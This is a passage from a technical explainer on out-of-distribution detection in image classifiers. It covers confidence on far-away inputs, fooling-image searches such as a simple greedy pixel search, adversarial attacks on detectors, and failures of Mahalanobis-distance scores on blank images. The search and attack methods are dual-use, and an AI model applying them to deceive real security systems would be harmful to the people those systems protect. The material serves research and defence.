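The second unit switches off at x = 4 and stays off for all larger x. Beyond that point, the lead of class A grows by 1 each time x increases by 1. At x = 10, the confidence is higher than anywhere in the training range, although no training example was near this input.

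The theorem holds for almost every direction, except rare ones in which two classes tie for the largest slope. It also assumes that no two classes have identical weights in any region, which fails where every unit in some layer is off, because the output there is constant. Hein and colleagues consider this assumption very mild for a normally trained network, but they know of no way to enforce or prevent it during training.

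The theorem covers networks with convolutions, residual connections and the usual forms of pooling. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that its scope is still narrower than people often assume, because it applies only to ReLU networks. Hendrycks and Gimpel's networks used GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the classifier with 91% confidence on noise. For large inputs, though, the two functions are nearly the same.

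Rescaling the softmax doesn't prevent high confidence on distant inputs. Some detectors, such as ODIN, divide all the logits by a constant called the temperature. With a temperature of 1,000, an input has to be about 1,000 times farther away to get the same confidence. But the gaps between its logits would be far larger than any on the training data, so a detector with an upper limit on those gaps could catch it. MSP can't, because it scores inputs with larger gaps as more familiar.

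### Scaling noise images, and the limits of pixel values

To test the theorem, Hein and colleagues multiplied uniform noise images by a factor α and found the smallest α that brought the confidence to 99.9%. Over 10,000 trials, the median factor was 1.5 for the MNIST network, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. Training the networks to give low confidence on noise raised the median to 45 for CIFAR-10 but left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

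Most of the scaled inputs are no longer images, because pixel values run from 0 to 1 and multiplying them by 8.1 takes most of them out of that range. The all-white image is as far from the all-black image as any image can be, but only about 1.7 times as far as typical uniform noise. The theorem requires that α can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to real images.

The researchers then clipped the scaled values back to the permitted range. Confidence stayed above 95% on 98.7% of the resulting images for MNIST and on at least 99.8% for the other three networks. Clipping makes the images valid but changes them a lot. At a scaling factor of 8.1, it sets 88% of the colour values to the maximum, which makes about two-thirds of the pixels pure white. The experiment shows that scaling easily produces valid images that the networks classify with very high confidence, but it doesn't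 measure their confidence on unscaled noise.

So the theorem shows that nothing in the design of a ReLU network limits its confidence on inputs far from the data. But it doesn't predict a particular confidence, such as 91%, on ordinary noise. The arithmetic of large logits explains that figure better.

Other kinds of data have no such limits. A patient's weight entered in grams instead of kilograms comes close to the situation the theorem describes, at least for one column. In *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026), the unbounded input is time, since a model can be given any future date. Predictions in that study reached their limiting values only a few years beyond the dates in the data supplied to the model.

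### Networks whose confidence fades with distance

High confidence far away isn't inevitable for every classifier. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function (RBF) networks, which compare the input x with each stored training example x_l:

z_k(x) = Σ_l w_kl · exp(−γ · distance(x, x_l)²)

Here w_kl is the weight of example l for class k, and γ controls how quickly an example's influence fades. Far from all the examples, every term is close to 0, so all the logits are close to 0 and the softmax gives each of the K classes a probability of about 1/K.

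Their second theorem says how far is far enough. Let W be the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. Every probability lies within ε of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest training example is at least

(1/γ) · ln( W / ln(1 + Kε) ).

For ten classes with W = 100 and γ = 1, a distance of at least 2.64 keeps every probability between 9% and 11%. Increasing W a hundredfold would raise this threshold only to 3.4, because each example's influence falls so steeply with distance.

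However, the guarantee is useful only if the distance between two images reflects how different their content is. Two photographs of the same dog can differ in nearly every pixel if the dog has moved, and an RBF network that works on raw pixels may treat the second as unfamiliar even if it was trained on the first. Hein and colleagues wrote that obtaining a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks is a very important open problem.

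### Drift towards a constant answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a pattern that at first seems to contradict the ReLU theorem. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions often moved towards a single fixed prediction. This was close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the best prediction a network could make without using the input. For a classifier, that solution gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data, which is 10% per class for CIFAR-10.

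They tested the idea on eight datasets of images and text. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a separate simple model to tell it apart from the training data, and they treated better accuracy as a sign of a more unfamiliar set. Predictions were generally closer to the constant answer on the more unfamiliar sets, both for artificially corrupted images and for natural changes, such as sketches of ImageNet classes.

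Smaller logits alone would make classifiers less confident, so Kang and colleagues also examined networks that predict a number and its uncertainty. These networks predicted greater uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, which outputs shrinking towards zero can't explain.

The proposed explanation is that training adapts the weights to the features of the training images, which occupy only a few of the many possible directions. Features of an unfamiliar image tend to point in other directions, so the weights pick up less of them. The signal weakens from layer to layer until the constants that each layer adds to its weighted sums dominate the output.

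Two measurements support this. In MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the weighted features in the later layers became smaller as the researchers rotated the images or added noise. When they replaced the features in a late layer with zeros, so that only the constants contributed, the output was close to the constant answer. They found similar trends in networks with and without normalisation layers.

They also put the drift to use. They trained a network to predict the reward for each possible decision about a CIFAR-10 image: +1 for naming the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Without seeing the image, naming any class earns

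0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

on average, so the best constant policy is to decline. The network declined more and more often as the researchers added noise. An ordinary classifier has no such option to drift towards and went on naming classes.

There are exceptions. When Kang and colleagues added isolated bright and dark pixels to photographs of faces, a network that estimates age moved away from its constant answer and predicted higher ages. They suspect the network had learned to read uneven texture as wrinkles. Images altered to mislead a digit classifier also moved its predictions away from the constant answer.

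The results on pure noise include more exceptions. The digit classifier of Qadeer and colleagues approached 100% confidence as its images turned into noise, and the Tiny ImageNet classifier from 2018 was more confident on Gaussian noise than on most real photographs. Uncertainty can also stop rising as noise increases. *Efficient Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration via Variance-Based Smoothing* (2025) reports that an ordinary network's uncertainty rose when the researchers added a little noise. When they applied speckle noise to radio and speech signals, however, the uncertainty levelled off at a noise level of about 0.6.

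### When each result applies

The theorem describes what happens as an input's size grows without limit. Kang and colleagues studied inputs of ordinary size, and their theory assumes a fixed upper limit on size, so the same network can show both effects.

Suppose a noise image points in a direction to which a ten-class network barely responds. The logit of one class rises by 0.05 for each unit of α, the other nine stay level, and the constants are all equal. At α = 1, the ordinary image, the top class gets 10.5%, close to the 10% it would get from the constants alone. At α = 100, its logit leads by 5 and it gets 94%. At α = 200, it gets 99.96%. The response is too weak to change the output much at normal size, but it grows with α while the constants stay the same, so it eventually determines the output.

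For photographs with valid pixel values, the drift is usually the more relevant of the two, but it doesn't guarantee low confidence. A digit classifier that is 99% confident on real digits and 91% confident on noise has moved towards the constant answer, but is still far from that answer's 10%. This fits Hendrycks and Gimpel's results. Kang and colleagues say that they can't yet characterise when the drift occurs or how far it goes, so evaluators have to test a particular classifier on the kind of input in question.

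### Designs that limit far-away confidence

Layer normalisation is one of the simplest changes that remove the unlimited growth. It rescales the numbers in a layer to a fixed average and spread, separately for each input, so multiplying them by 1,000 beforehand makes practically no difference afterwards. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) note in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that the layers after it, including the logits, therefore stay bounded. Batch normalisation doesn't have this effect, because it normally rescales a new input with averages and spreads from the training data, so a very large input stays very large.

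Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, analysed trained networks in the theoretical limit of infinitely wide layers. They showed that at least one layer norm keeps the expected output within a bound set by the training data, however far the input is from that data, whereas without one the expected output can grow indefinitely for some training sets. In their experiments with small networks fitted to simple curves, an ordinary network continued the trend at the edge of the data indefinitely, while the output of a network with a layer norm soon levelled off.

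A bounded output can still give very high confidence. Unscaled layer norm over 512 features produces a vector of length √512 ≈ 22.6. If the weights of two classes differ by a vector of length 0.5, the gap between their logits can reach 11.3. A class that leads each of nine others by that much gets a softmax confidence of 99.99%. Ziomek and colleagues also show that the architecture alone doesn't set a single output limit for all networks that fit the same training data, because the weights after the layer norm can be arbitrarily large. Their guarantee depends on how training chooses the weights, and they proved it for regression, so it doesn't establish that softmax confidence will be low.

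Rashid and colleagues instead add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs, whose logit grows faster than the others as the features get larger. In their method, PreLoad, the logit of an ordinary class is a weighted sum of the features, while the logit of the extra class is a weighted sum of their squares, with only positive weights. For example, suppose a single feature has a weight of 2 for an ordinary class and 0.1 for the extra one. When the feature is 10, the logits are 20 and 10, so the ordinary class wins. When it is 100, they are 200 and 1,000, so the extra class wins, as it would with any positive weight once the feature is large enough.

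To test this, they multiplied uniform noise by 10,000. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, standard networks accepted between 99.4% and 100% of the scaled noise on all five datasets, while PreLoad accepted none.

The guarantee has little bearing on ordinary unfamiliar images, as the same study's CIFAR-10 results show. The last column averages over six sets of valid images, two of which are noise.

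| Method | Scaled noise accepted | Valid unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network with MSP | 100% | 51.1% |
| Bell curves fitted to the feature vectors | 0% | 38.0% |
| Extra class without squares | 20% | 5.7% |
| PreLoad (extra class with squares) | 0% | 6.0% |

The extra-class method needs the squares to reject the scaled noise, but it does just as well without them on valid images. Both versions train on 300,000 additional images as examples of unfamiliar inputs, which probably accounts for most of their advantage on valid images. The method with the bell curves, which uses no such images, rejects all of the scaled noise but still accepts more than a third of the valid unfamiliar images.

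*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines an ordinary classifier with a second ReLU network that detects whether the input is familiar. It proves that the joint confidence decreases as the input moves away from the training data. As with PreLoad, the guarantee covers extreme distances that ordinary photographs and unscaled noise never reach.

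## Can a search find noise-like inputs that random sampling misses?

A search can find noise-like inputs that cause confident mistakes even when random sampling finds none. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a network until it never gave any class a probability above 50% on Gaussian noise. They then moved every pixel of a noise image up or down by a fixed amount, in whichever direction raised the probability of a chosen class, and this single step produced confident mistakes again.

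Random samples measure the average case, while a search looks for the worst case, the input on which the detector fails most badly.

### What 400 samples without a failure show

Suppose a detector wrongly accepts a share p of some kind of noise. The chance that it rejects 400 independent samples in a row is (1 − p)^400. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/400) ≈ 0.75%.

An upper bound of 0.75% with 95% confidence means that if the true share were higher, a clean result would occur less than one time in 20.

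The bound doesn't constrain the worst image. There are about 10^1888 possible MNIST-sized images, and 0.75% of them is still about 10^1886. Even if the detector accepted only one in 10^100, it would accept about 10^1788 bad images, and random sampling would in practice never find one.

A search can find such images because it gets feedback. Someone guessing a hidden string of 100 binary digits at random will be right about once in 10^30 tries. But if they are told after each guess how many digits are correct, they can flip one digit at a time, keep the flips that raise the count, and find the string within about 100 tries. A search can use a classifier's confidence in the same way, by keeping the changes to an image that raise it.

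### Rare failures can be close to ordinary noise

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) connects the two cases with a theorem about Gaussian noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a model fails on a share μ of noisy images, with μ below one half, then the median Euclidean distance from a noisy image to the nearest failure is at most σ·z, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ.

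For CIFAR-sized images, which have 3,072 colour values, and σ = 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale, the formula gives these limits:

| Failure rate | z | Median distance at most | Change per value, if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3 | 0.23 | 1 grey level of 255 |
| One in a million | 4.8 | 0.48 | 2 grey levels |
| One in 10^100 | 21.3 | 2.1 | 10 grey levels |

A typical sample of this noise lies 5.5 from its centre, so even the last limit is less than half that distance. The theorem holds for any model with a failure rate above zero, but it doesn't guarantee that the change can be spread evenly.

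Ford and colleagues tested the relationship on noisy photographs, which still have a correct label, rather than on pure noise. For the five models they examined, the nearest failures that a search found were almost as far away as the theorem allows. A model that sometimes fails on random noise can therefore be expected to have failures roughly this close to an image.

### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune searched for meaningless images that a classifier labels with high confidence, which they called fooling images (*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, 2014). Their evolutionary algorithm stores the best image found so far for each class. It repeatedly picks a stored image, alters it at random and runs the classifier on the result. The new image replaces the stored image for any class where it gets higher confidence.

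The search produced images in two ways. In one, each pixel started as random noise and changed independently. In the other, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns. Both methods soon produced images that looked nothing like digits but that a digit classifier labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

The independent pixels worked less well against AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the thousand classes was 22%, though images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. The patterns reached a median of 88% after 5,000 generations. Many contained a hint of their class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, so they weren't entirely meaningless.

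Goodfellow and colleagues called the evolutionary algorithms "overkill (or perhaps only needed on ImageNet)". They gave a digit classifier 10,000 Gaussian noise images, and it assigned some class a probability above 50% for 98% of them. Their noise had a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of its values fell outside a 0-to-1 pixel range, which may have raised the classifier's confidence.

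But random noise reached only some of the classes. The digit classifier labelled 45% of its mistakes as 5 and none as 8. A CIFAR-10 classifier labelled half of its mistakes as frogs and none as aeroplanes, cars, horses, ships or trucks. When Goodfellow and colleagues added one search step towards a chosen class, the classifier gave the input that label 75% of the time on average, and 25% of the time when the chosen class was aeroplanes. Random sampling alone had missed the noise-like inputs that the classifier labels as aeroplanes.

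Nguyen and colleagues also retrained the classifiers with fooling images as an extra class, then searched again. For ImageNet, the median confidence on the new patterns fell from 88% to 12%. For digits, 15 rounds of retraining didn't help. They suspect the patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. The retrained ImageNet classifier put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the same kind of pattern generator into the fooling class. It had apparently learned the generator's style, which would be little help against a different search.

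### A simpler search on newer classifiers

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated these experiments on newer networks and introduced a much simpler search. It starts with a black image and a target class, then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a random pixel and one of its three colour channels.
2. Set that channel to a random value.
3. Keep the change if the classifier's confidence in the target class rises, and undo it otherwise.

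The search requires the classifier's output probabilities but not its weights. Gupta and colleagues ran it for 50,000 tries on each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They tested AlexNet, ResNet-50 (a deeper convolutional network) and ViT-B/16 (a transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches).

| Classifier | Median confidence | Mean confidence | Median share of pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
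| AlexNet | 96.85% | 75.42% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.02% | 79.53% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.61% | 99.41% | 3.62% |

For ResNet-50, 1.25% is about 630 of the image's 50,176 pixels, and the rest stay black. The search did poorly on some classes for AlexNet and ResNet-50, which lowered their means, but it succeeded on every class for ViT-B/16.

The repeated experiments also explain part of the 2014 result. Evolving independent pixels on AlexNet gave a median confidence of 26% with 8,000 tries per class, close to the original figure, and 99.9% with 50,000. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no high-confidence inputs exist.

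The new search worked best when it started from a black image, somewhat more slowly from a white one, and worst from random pixels. A simple check for mostly black images would catch the examples in the table. An attacker who knew about the check could start from another image, but might need more tries.

Gupta and colleagues then retrained the models with an added class for fooling images, using 10,000 of them, and searched again with up to 150,000 tries. The median confidence was slightly higher than before for all three models, at 97.2% for AlexNet, 99.7% for ResNet-50 and 99.99% for ViT-B/16. Retraining did stop one older search, evolved pixels, whose median confidence on ResNet-50 fell from 79.5% to 2.6%.

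They conclude that retraining offers no meaningful resilience, but their experiment is too limited to establish that. They retrained only the last layer, so the feature vectors stayed the same, and they gave the new search three times as many tries. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole ImageNet network on the enlarged dataset, it resisted their search much better.

### The shape of a classifier's decision regions

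A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each class. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a class's region can be far larger than the part that contains training images. Training has to separate lizards from dogs, but the lizard region can extend indefinitely on the side away from the dogs. The classifier can therefore be highly confident that an image deep inside this region is a lizard, even if the image doesn't resemble one. The theorem on ReLU networks describes the extreme case.

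Radial basis function networks, whose confidence falls with distance, don't have this problem. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one on the Gaussian noise that fooled the digit classifier, and it made no mistakes, but they found that such networks generalise poorly.

The greedy search also shows that the confident regions are easy to reach. It starts from a black image and changes one value at a time, raising the confidence with each change, and it reaches a confident prediction for nearly every class. Gupta and colleagues infer that fooling images are abundant. But as with the hidden string, the fact that a target is easy to reach doesn't show what share of the space it occupies.

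### Does the worst case matter without an attacker?

Fooling images are mostly irrelevant to a system whose noisy inputs come from a faulty camera sensor. That noise doesn't depend on the classifier's output, so the failure rate on it is what matters. If the system receives a million noisy images a day, a failure rate of 0.75% means 7,500 errors a day, while a failure with a probability of one in 10^100 will almost certainly never happen.

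A program that generates a million candidate designs and keeps those with the highest classifier score is also running a search, even though nobody intends harm. Failures close to a photograph can also be a sign that the classifier is sensitive to random noise. In experiments by Ford and colleagues, the closer the nearest failure was to a photograph, the less random noise it generally took to make the classifier fail 1% of the time.

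The worst case matters when an attacker can look for it. Nguyen and colleagues imagine someone presenting noise in place of a face or fingerprint to a security system. The greedy search would take many thousands of queries, so a service could obstruct it by limiting queries or withholding probabilities. These defenses wouldn't stop an attacker who prepares images on another network. When Nguyen and colleagues swapped fooling images between two ImageNet networks of the same design, 64% kept their label, though only 6% got at least 99% confidence from both.

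### Detectors built to withstand deliberate changes

An attacker can also start from an unfamiliar image and change it very slightly until the detector accepts it. Researchers usually limit how much any single colour value can change, and call the limit ε. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) reports the worst-case AUROC, which is the AUROC when each OOD image is replaced with its highest-scoring version within ε. On smoothed noise, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had an AUROC of 98%. After a search with ε = 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels, it was at most 0.7%, so the altered noise images almost always got higher confidence than real photographs.

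Most other work has studied natural OOD images. In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) changed each pixel value in both ID and OOD images by at most one grey level. For the best existing CIFAR-10 detector they tested, the FPR95 (here the share of OOD images accepted) rose from 4% to 99%. Training on altered images of both kinds reduced this to 42%.

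That defence didn't hold up against larger changes. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, allowed changes of eight grey levels, and every earlier CIFAR-10 detector they tested fell below an AUROC of 50%. Their own detector, which also trains on generated feature vectors, kept an AUROC of 69%. They found that some earlier tests had been too easy because the search tried to make the classifier choose a wrong class instead of targeting the detector's score. One detector had an AUROC of 81% when the search targeted the classifier on ID images, but 54% when it targeted the detector's score.

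Training a detector on random noise doesn't seem to be enough to make it robust to attack. In *RODEO* (2025), a detector that used Gaussian noise as its example outliers had an AUROC of 15% under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 70% for one whose outliers were adapted to the training data.

When a search fails, a better one might still succeed, so some researchers use proofs instead. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) calculate an upper limit on confidence for every image within ε of a given one. The method tracks the lowest and highest value each unit can take. If a unit computes 2a − b, where a = 0.5 and b = 0.3 and each can vary by up to 0.01 in either direction, its output must lie between 0.67 and 0.73. Repeating this layer by layer gives a limit on the final output.

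Meinke and colleagues apply the method to a separate network that estimates the probability that an input is familiar. If that probability can't exceed 20% anywhere within ε, the confidence of their combined ten-class model can't exceed 0.9 × 20% + 10% = 28%. On smoothed noise, they proved a worst-case AUROC of at least 38.2%, and their strongest search brought it down to 38.8%, so the true worst case lies between those figures. The classifier's accuracy hardly changed. But an AUROC of 38% is below chance, and they report that no method at the time could prove a useful limit on the share of altered images accepted at a fixed threshold.

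*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) proposes ROSS, a defence that requires no retraining. ROSS adds random noise to 25 copies of each input and takes the median of their scores. If the median is above the lowest 5% of medians for familiar images, the input also gets a bonus for having similar scores across the copies. The idea is that scores for unfamiliar inputs tend to be less stable.

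The attack searched for changes of up to eight grey levels that would make natural OOD images look familiar. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the AUROC of MSP to 4%, and ROSS raised this to 53%, barely above chance. On CIFAR-100, ROSS reached only 38%. The protection also lowers the AUROC on unaltered images. With an entropy-based score on CIFAR-10, a small amount of added noise gave an AUROC of 91% without an attack and 19% with one. Four times as much noise gave 85% without an attack and 54% with one.

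These attacks targeted the underlying score rather than all of ROSS. Stoica and colleagues also tried a search against the complete detector and found it slightly less effective, but they ran it with only five noisy copies and a limit of four grey levels.

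## What does distance in feature space reveal about a synthetic input?

A distance score measures how far an input's feature vector is from those of the training data. It can flag an input that fits one class better than the others but fits none of them well, which confidence can miss because it compares the classes only with one another. On noise and blank images, distance sometimes works far better than confidence and sometimes far worse.

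### Four scores

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the distance score that much later work builds on. They compute the average feature vector μ_c of each class c over the training data, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies around the class averages and which features vary together. All classes share the same Σ. For an input with feature vector h, the squared Mahalanobis distance to class c is

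D_c(h) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The factor Σ⁻¹ expresses every difference in units of the training features' own spread. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared this score with several others, including these three:

| Score | Formula (high = familiar) |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | −min_c D_c(h) |
| Relative Mahalanobis | −min_c [D_c(h) − D_0(h)] |
| Nearest neighbour | −(distance from h/‖h‖ to the K-th closest training vector) |
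| Cosine similarity | max_c μ_cᵀh / (‖μ_c‖ ‖h‖) |

D_0 is the Mahalanobis distance to the average of all training images, using the spread of the whole training set regardless of class. The nearest-neighbour score first divides every vector by its length ‖h‖. Bitterwolf and colleagues set K to 1,000 for this score. The score makes no assumption about the shape of the classes, but the detector has to store all the training vectors. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between h and a class average.

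These scores can disagree even with two features and one class. Suppose the class average is (10, 5), the standard deviation is 4 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second, and the two vary independently. Σ then has 16 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

| Input | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (16, 5) | 6.0 | 1.5 | 0.987 |
| B = (10, 7) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.989 |
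| C = (5, 2.5) | 5.6 | 5.2 | 1.000 |

B is closest to the average by Euclidean distance. A is closest by Mahalanobis distance because it differs by 6 in a feature that often varies by 4, while B differs by 2 in a feature that rarely varies by more than 1. C has the highest cosine similarity because it points in the same direction as the average, though it is half as long.

Σ also accounts for correlations. If two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the same Euclidean distance from an average at (0, 0). But the squared Mahalanobis distance is 1.05 for (1, 1) and 20 for (1, −1), because the features normally rise and fall together.

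Lee and colleagues tested Mahalanobis distance on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, MSP accepted 67.5% of the house numbers and Mahalanobis distance accepted 45.5%. Most of the improvement over MSP came from two additions, which lowered the share to 3.6%. One combines the distances from several layers, and the other slightly changes each input to raise its score before measuring it again.

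### What the softmax leaves out

Lee and colleagues justified the score by connecting it to the softmax. If the features of each class follow a bell curve with the same Σ, and all classes are equally common, then the probability of each class is the softmax of the values −½D_c(h). Multiplying out the brackets gives

−½D_c(h) = μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹h − ½μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c − ½hᵀΣ⁻¹h

The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The other two terms are a weighted sum of the features and a constant, which is the same form as the network's last layer. The softmax therefore discards the term that grows as the feature vector moves away from all the classes together.

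For example, take two classes with averages (−2, 0) and (2, 0) and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. An input at (2, 0), exactly on the second average, has squared distances of 16 and 0 to the two averages. The second class leads by half the difference, or 8 in log-odds, which gives it a probability of 99.97%. An input at (2, 10) has squared distances of 116 and 100, so the second class gets the same probability. But this input is 10 standard deviations from the nearest class average, so a Mahalanobis detector would flag it easily.

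The relative score wouldn't distinguish the two inputs. Over both classes together, the average is (0, 0) and the variances are 5 and 1, so D_0 is 0.8 for the first input and 100.8 for the second. The relative distance is −0.8 for both. Researchers proposed this version for near OOD inputs, where subtracting D_0 may help by removing variation that doesn't help tell the classes apart. But the subtraction can also remove the evidence that an input is far from all the training data.

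### Different inputs with the same features

No distance in feature space can separate inputs that the network maps to the same feature vector. A typical ImageNet classifier reduces about 150,000 colour values to one or two thousand features, so many images must share nearly the same vector.

Suppose a network's first layer computes only differences between neighbouring pixels. Every difference is 0 in a black, white or grey image, so all three get identical features. Later layers can't recover the brightness, so every score computed from those features, including MSP, is also the same for all three. Real networks retain some information about colour and brightness, but the training loss doesn't favour preserving differences that are irrelevant to their classes.

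Since distinctions between inputs can only disappear from one layer to the next, it can help to measure distance earlier in the network. In a CIFAR-10 classifier, Lee and colleagues often got better detection from early layers than from the final one. *TrustMix* (2026) also reports that, in deeper networks, averaging the Mahalanobis distances of several layers gives a better signal than using the last layer alone.

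### Results on the 17 unit tests

Bitterwolf and colleagues applied their 17 unit tests, with 400 images each, to 26 ImageNet classifiers. The tests cover noise, shuffled pixels, blobs, several patterns of stripes, and black, white, grey and single-colour images. As before, a detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images.

The table shows the percentage of images accepted in seven of the tests. ConvNext is a modern convolutional network, and ViT is a transformer. "Pretrained" means the network first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,800 classes. ViM measures how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features and adds the result as the logit of an extra class.

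| Network and score | Black | White | Grey | Single colour | Two-valued noise | Smoothed noise | Horizontal stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, pretrained: MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| ViT, pretrained: Mahalanobis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ViT, pretrained: ViM | 0 | 100 | 46 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ViT, pretrained: cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvNext, pretrained: MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 13.5 |
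| ConvNext, pretrained: Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.8 | 42.5 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvNext, pretrained: ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 41.2 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvNext, pretrained: cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvNext, ImageNet only: MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 60.5 |
| ConvNext, ImageNet only: Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 27.5 | 87.5 |
| ConvNext, ImageNet only: ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 24.5 | 98 |
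| ConvNext, ImageNet only: cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27.5 |

With the pretrained ViT, Mahalanobis distance rejected every image in these tests. With both ConvNexts, it accepted every black, white and grey image, while MSP accepted none. Similar-looking tests are still worth running separately. With the pretrained ConvNext, Mahalanobis distance accepted only 2.8% of images in a random single colour, so testing only those would have missed its complete failure on black images.

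Mahalanobis distance, relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers, although they were among the better scores on natural images. Cosine similarity failed several tests on only 7.

With ConvNext, MSP and cosine similarity both rejected all the black images, using the same feature vector as Mahalanobis distance. The features must therefore differ between black images and most photographs, so the problem is how Mahalanobis distance measures that difference.

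### Why short feature vectors pass

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced much of the problem to the length of the feature vector. Images with little variation, such as black ones, often produce small activations throughout the network, which result in a short feature vector. In many networks, the input then has a small Mahalanobis distance, so the detector classifies it as familiar.

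A short vector can be closer to a class average than the class's own members are, even when the average isn't short, because with many features ordinary members are far from the average too. Suppose there are 1,000 independent features, each with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 within the class. Each feature adds about 1 to a member's squared distance, for a total of about 1,000, and 95% of members have a squared distance below roughly 1,075. A vector of zeros differs from the average by 0.5 in each feature, so its squared distance is only 1,000 × 0.25 = 250, which is smaller than that of practically any real member.

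An unfamiliar input can have a feature vector that is the usual length for this class but at right angles to the class average. If we multiply that vector by α, its squared distance from the average is 1,250α² + 250.

| α | Squared distance | Result at a threshold of 1,075 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,250 | Flagged |
| 1 | 1,500 | Flagged |
| 0.5 | 563 | Accepted |
| 0 | 250 | Accepted |

Müller and Hein did this experiment on a real network, SwinV2, a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k. They rescaled the feature vectors of unfamiliar photographs and left those of familiar ones unchanged. At twice the original length, the detector accepted none of the unfamiliar images. It accepted all of them from about half the original length down to zero, where they all had the same vector.

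Shortening the vector usually lowers confidence, because it also shrinks the gaps between the logits. In a ten-class network, halving the top logit's lead over each of the others from 5 to 2.5 lowers the confidence from 94% to 58%. This probably explains why MSP rejected the black images that Mahalanobis distance accepted. Very long vectors can instead produce near-certain predictions, as in the theorem on ReLU networks, but their Mahalanobis distance is very large.

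Length matters so much because it varies more than the bell-curve model predicts. Under that model, nearly all class members in the example with 1,000 features have lengths between 34 and 37. In SwinV2, lengths vary far more, both within and between classes. The classes also differ in how widely their features spread, so a single Σ can't describe them all well. Müller and Hein measured this mismatch as the average squared relative difference between a class's variance and the shared one. It was 0.26 for SwinV2 but only 0.05 for a ViT that works well with Mahalanobis distance. That ViT's feature vectors varied little in length, and their length had no visible relation to the distance score.

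The ViT's good behaviour seems to depend on details of its training. Another ViT started from the same pretrained weights, but its final training on ImageNet used a different learning rate and different image alterations. It classified photographs slightly more accurately, yet its Mahalanobis detector failed 16 of the 17 unit tests. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) notes that further training of a whole pretrained network can distort its features and make it worse at handling unfamiliar inputs. A good unit-test result for one network may not hold for another with the same design and pretraining.

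### Removing the length

Müller and Hein fix the problem by dividing every feature vector by its length before computing the class averages, Σ and the distances, so that multiplying a vector by any positive α has no effect. The method doesn't require retraining the network and, as *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) points out, has no settings to tune.

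They repeated the unit tests on 39 networks. The table shows how many tests some of these networks failed. CLIP is a pretraining method that matches images with captions, and DeiT3 is a way of training ViTs.

| Network | Before normalization | After normalization |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, CLIP pretraining | 14 | 0 |
| SwinV2, pretrained | 10 | 0 |
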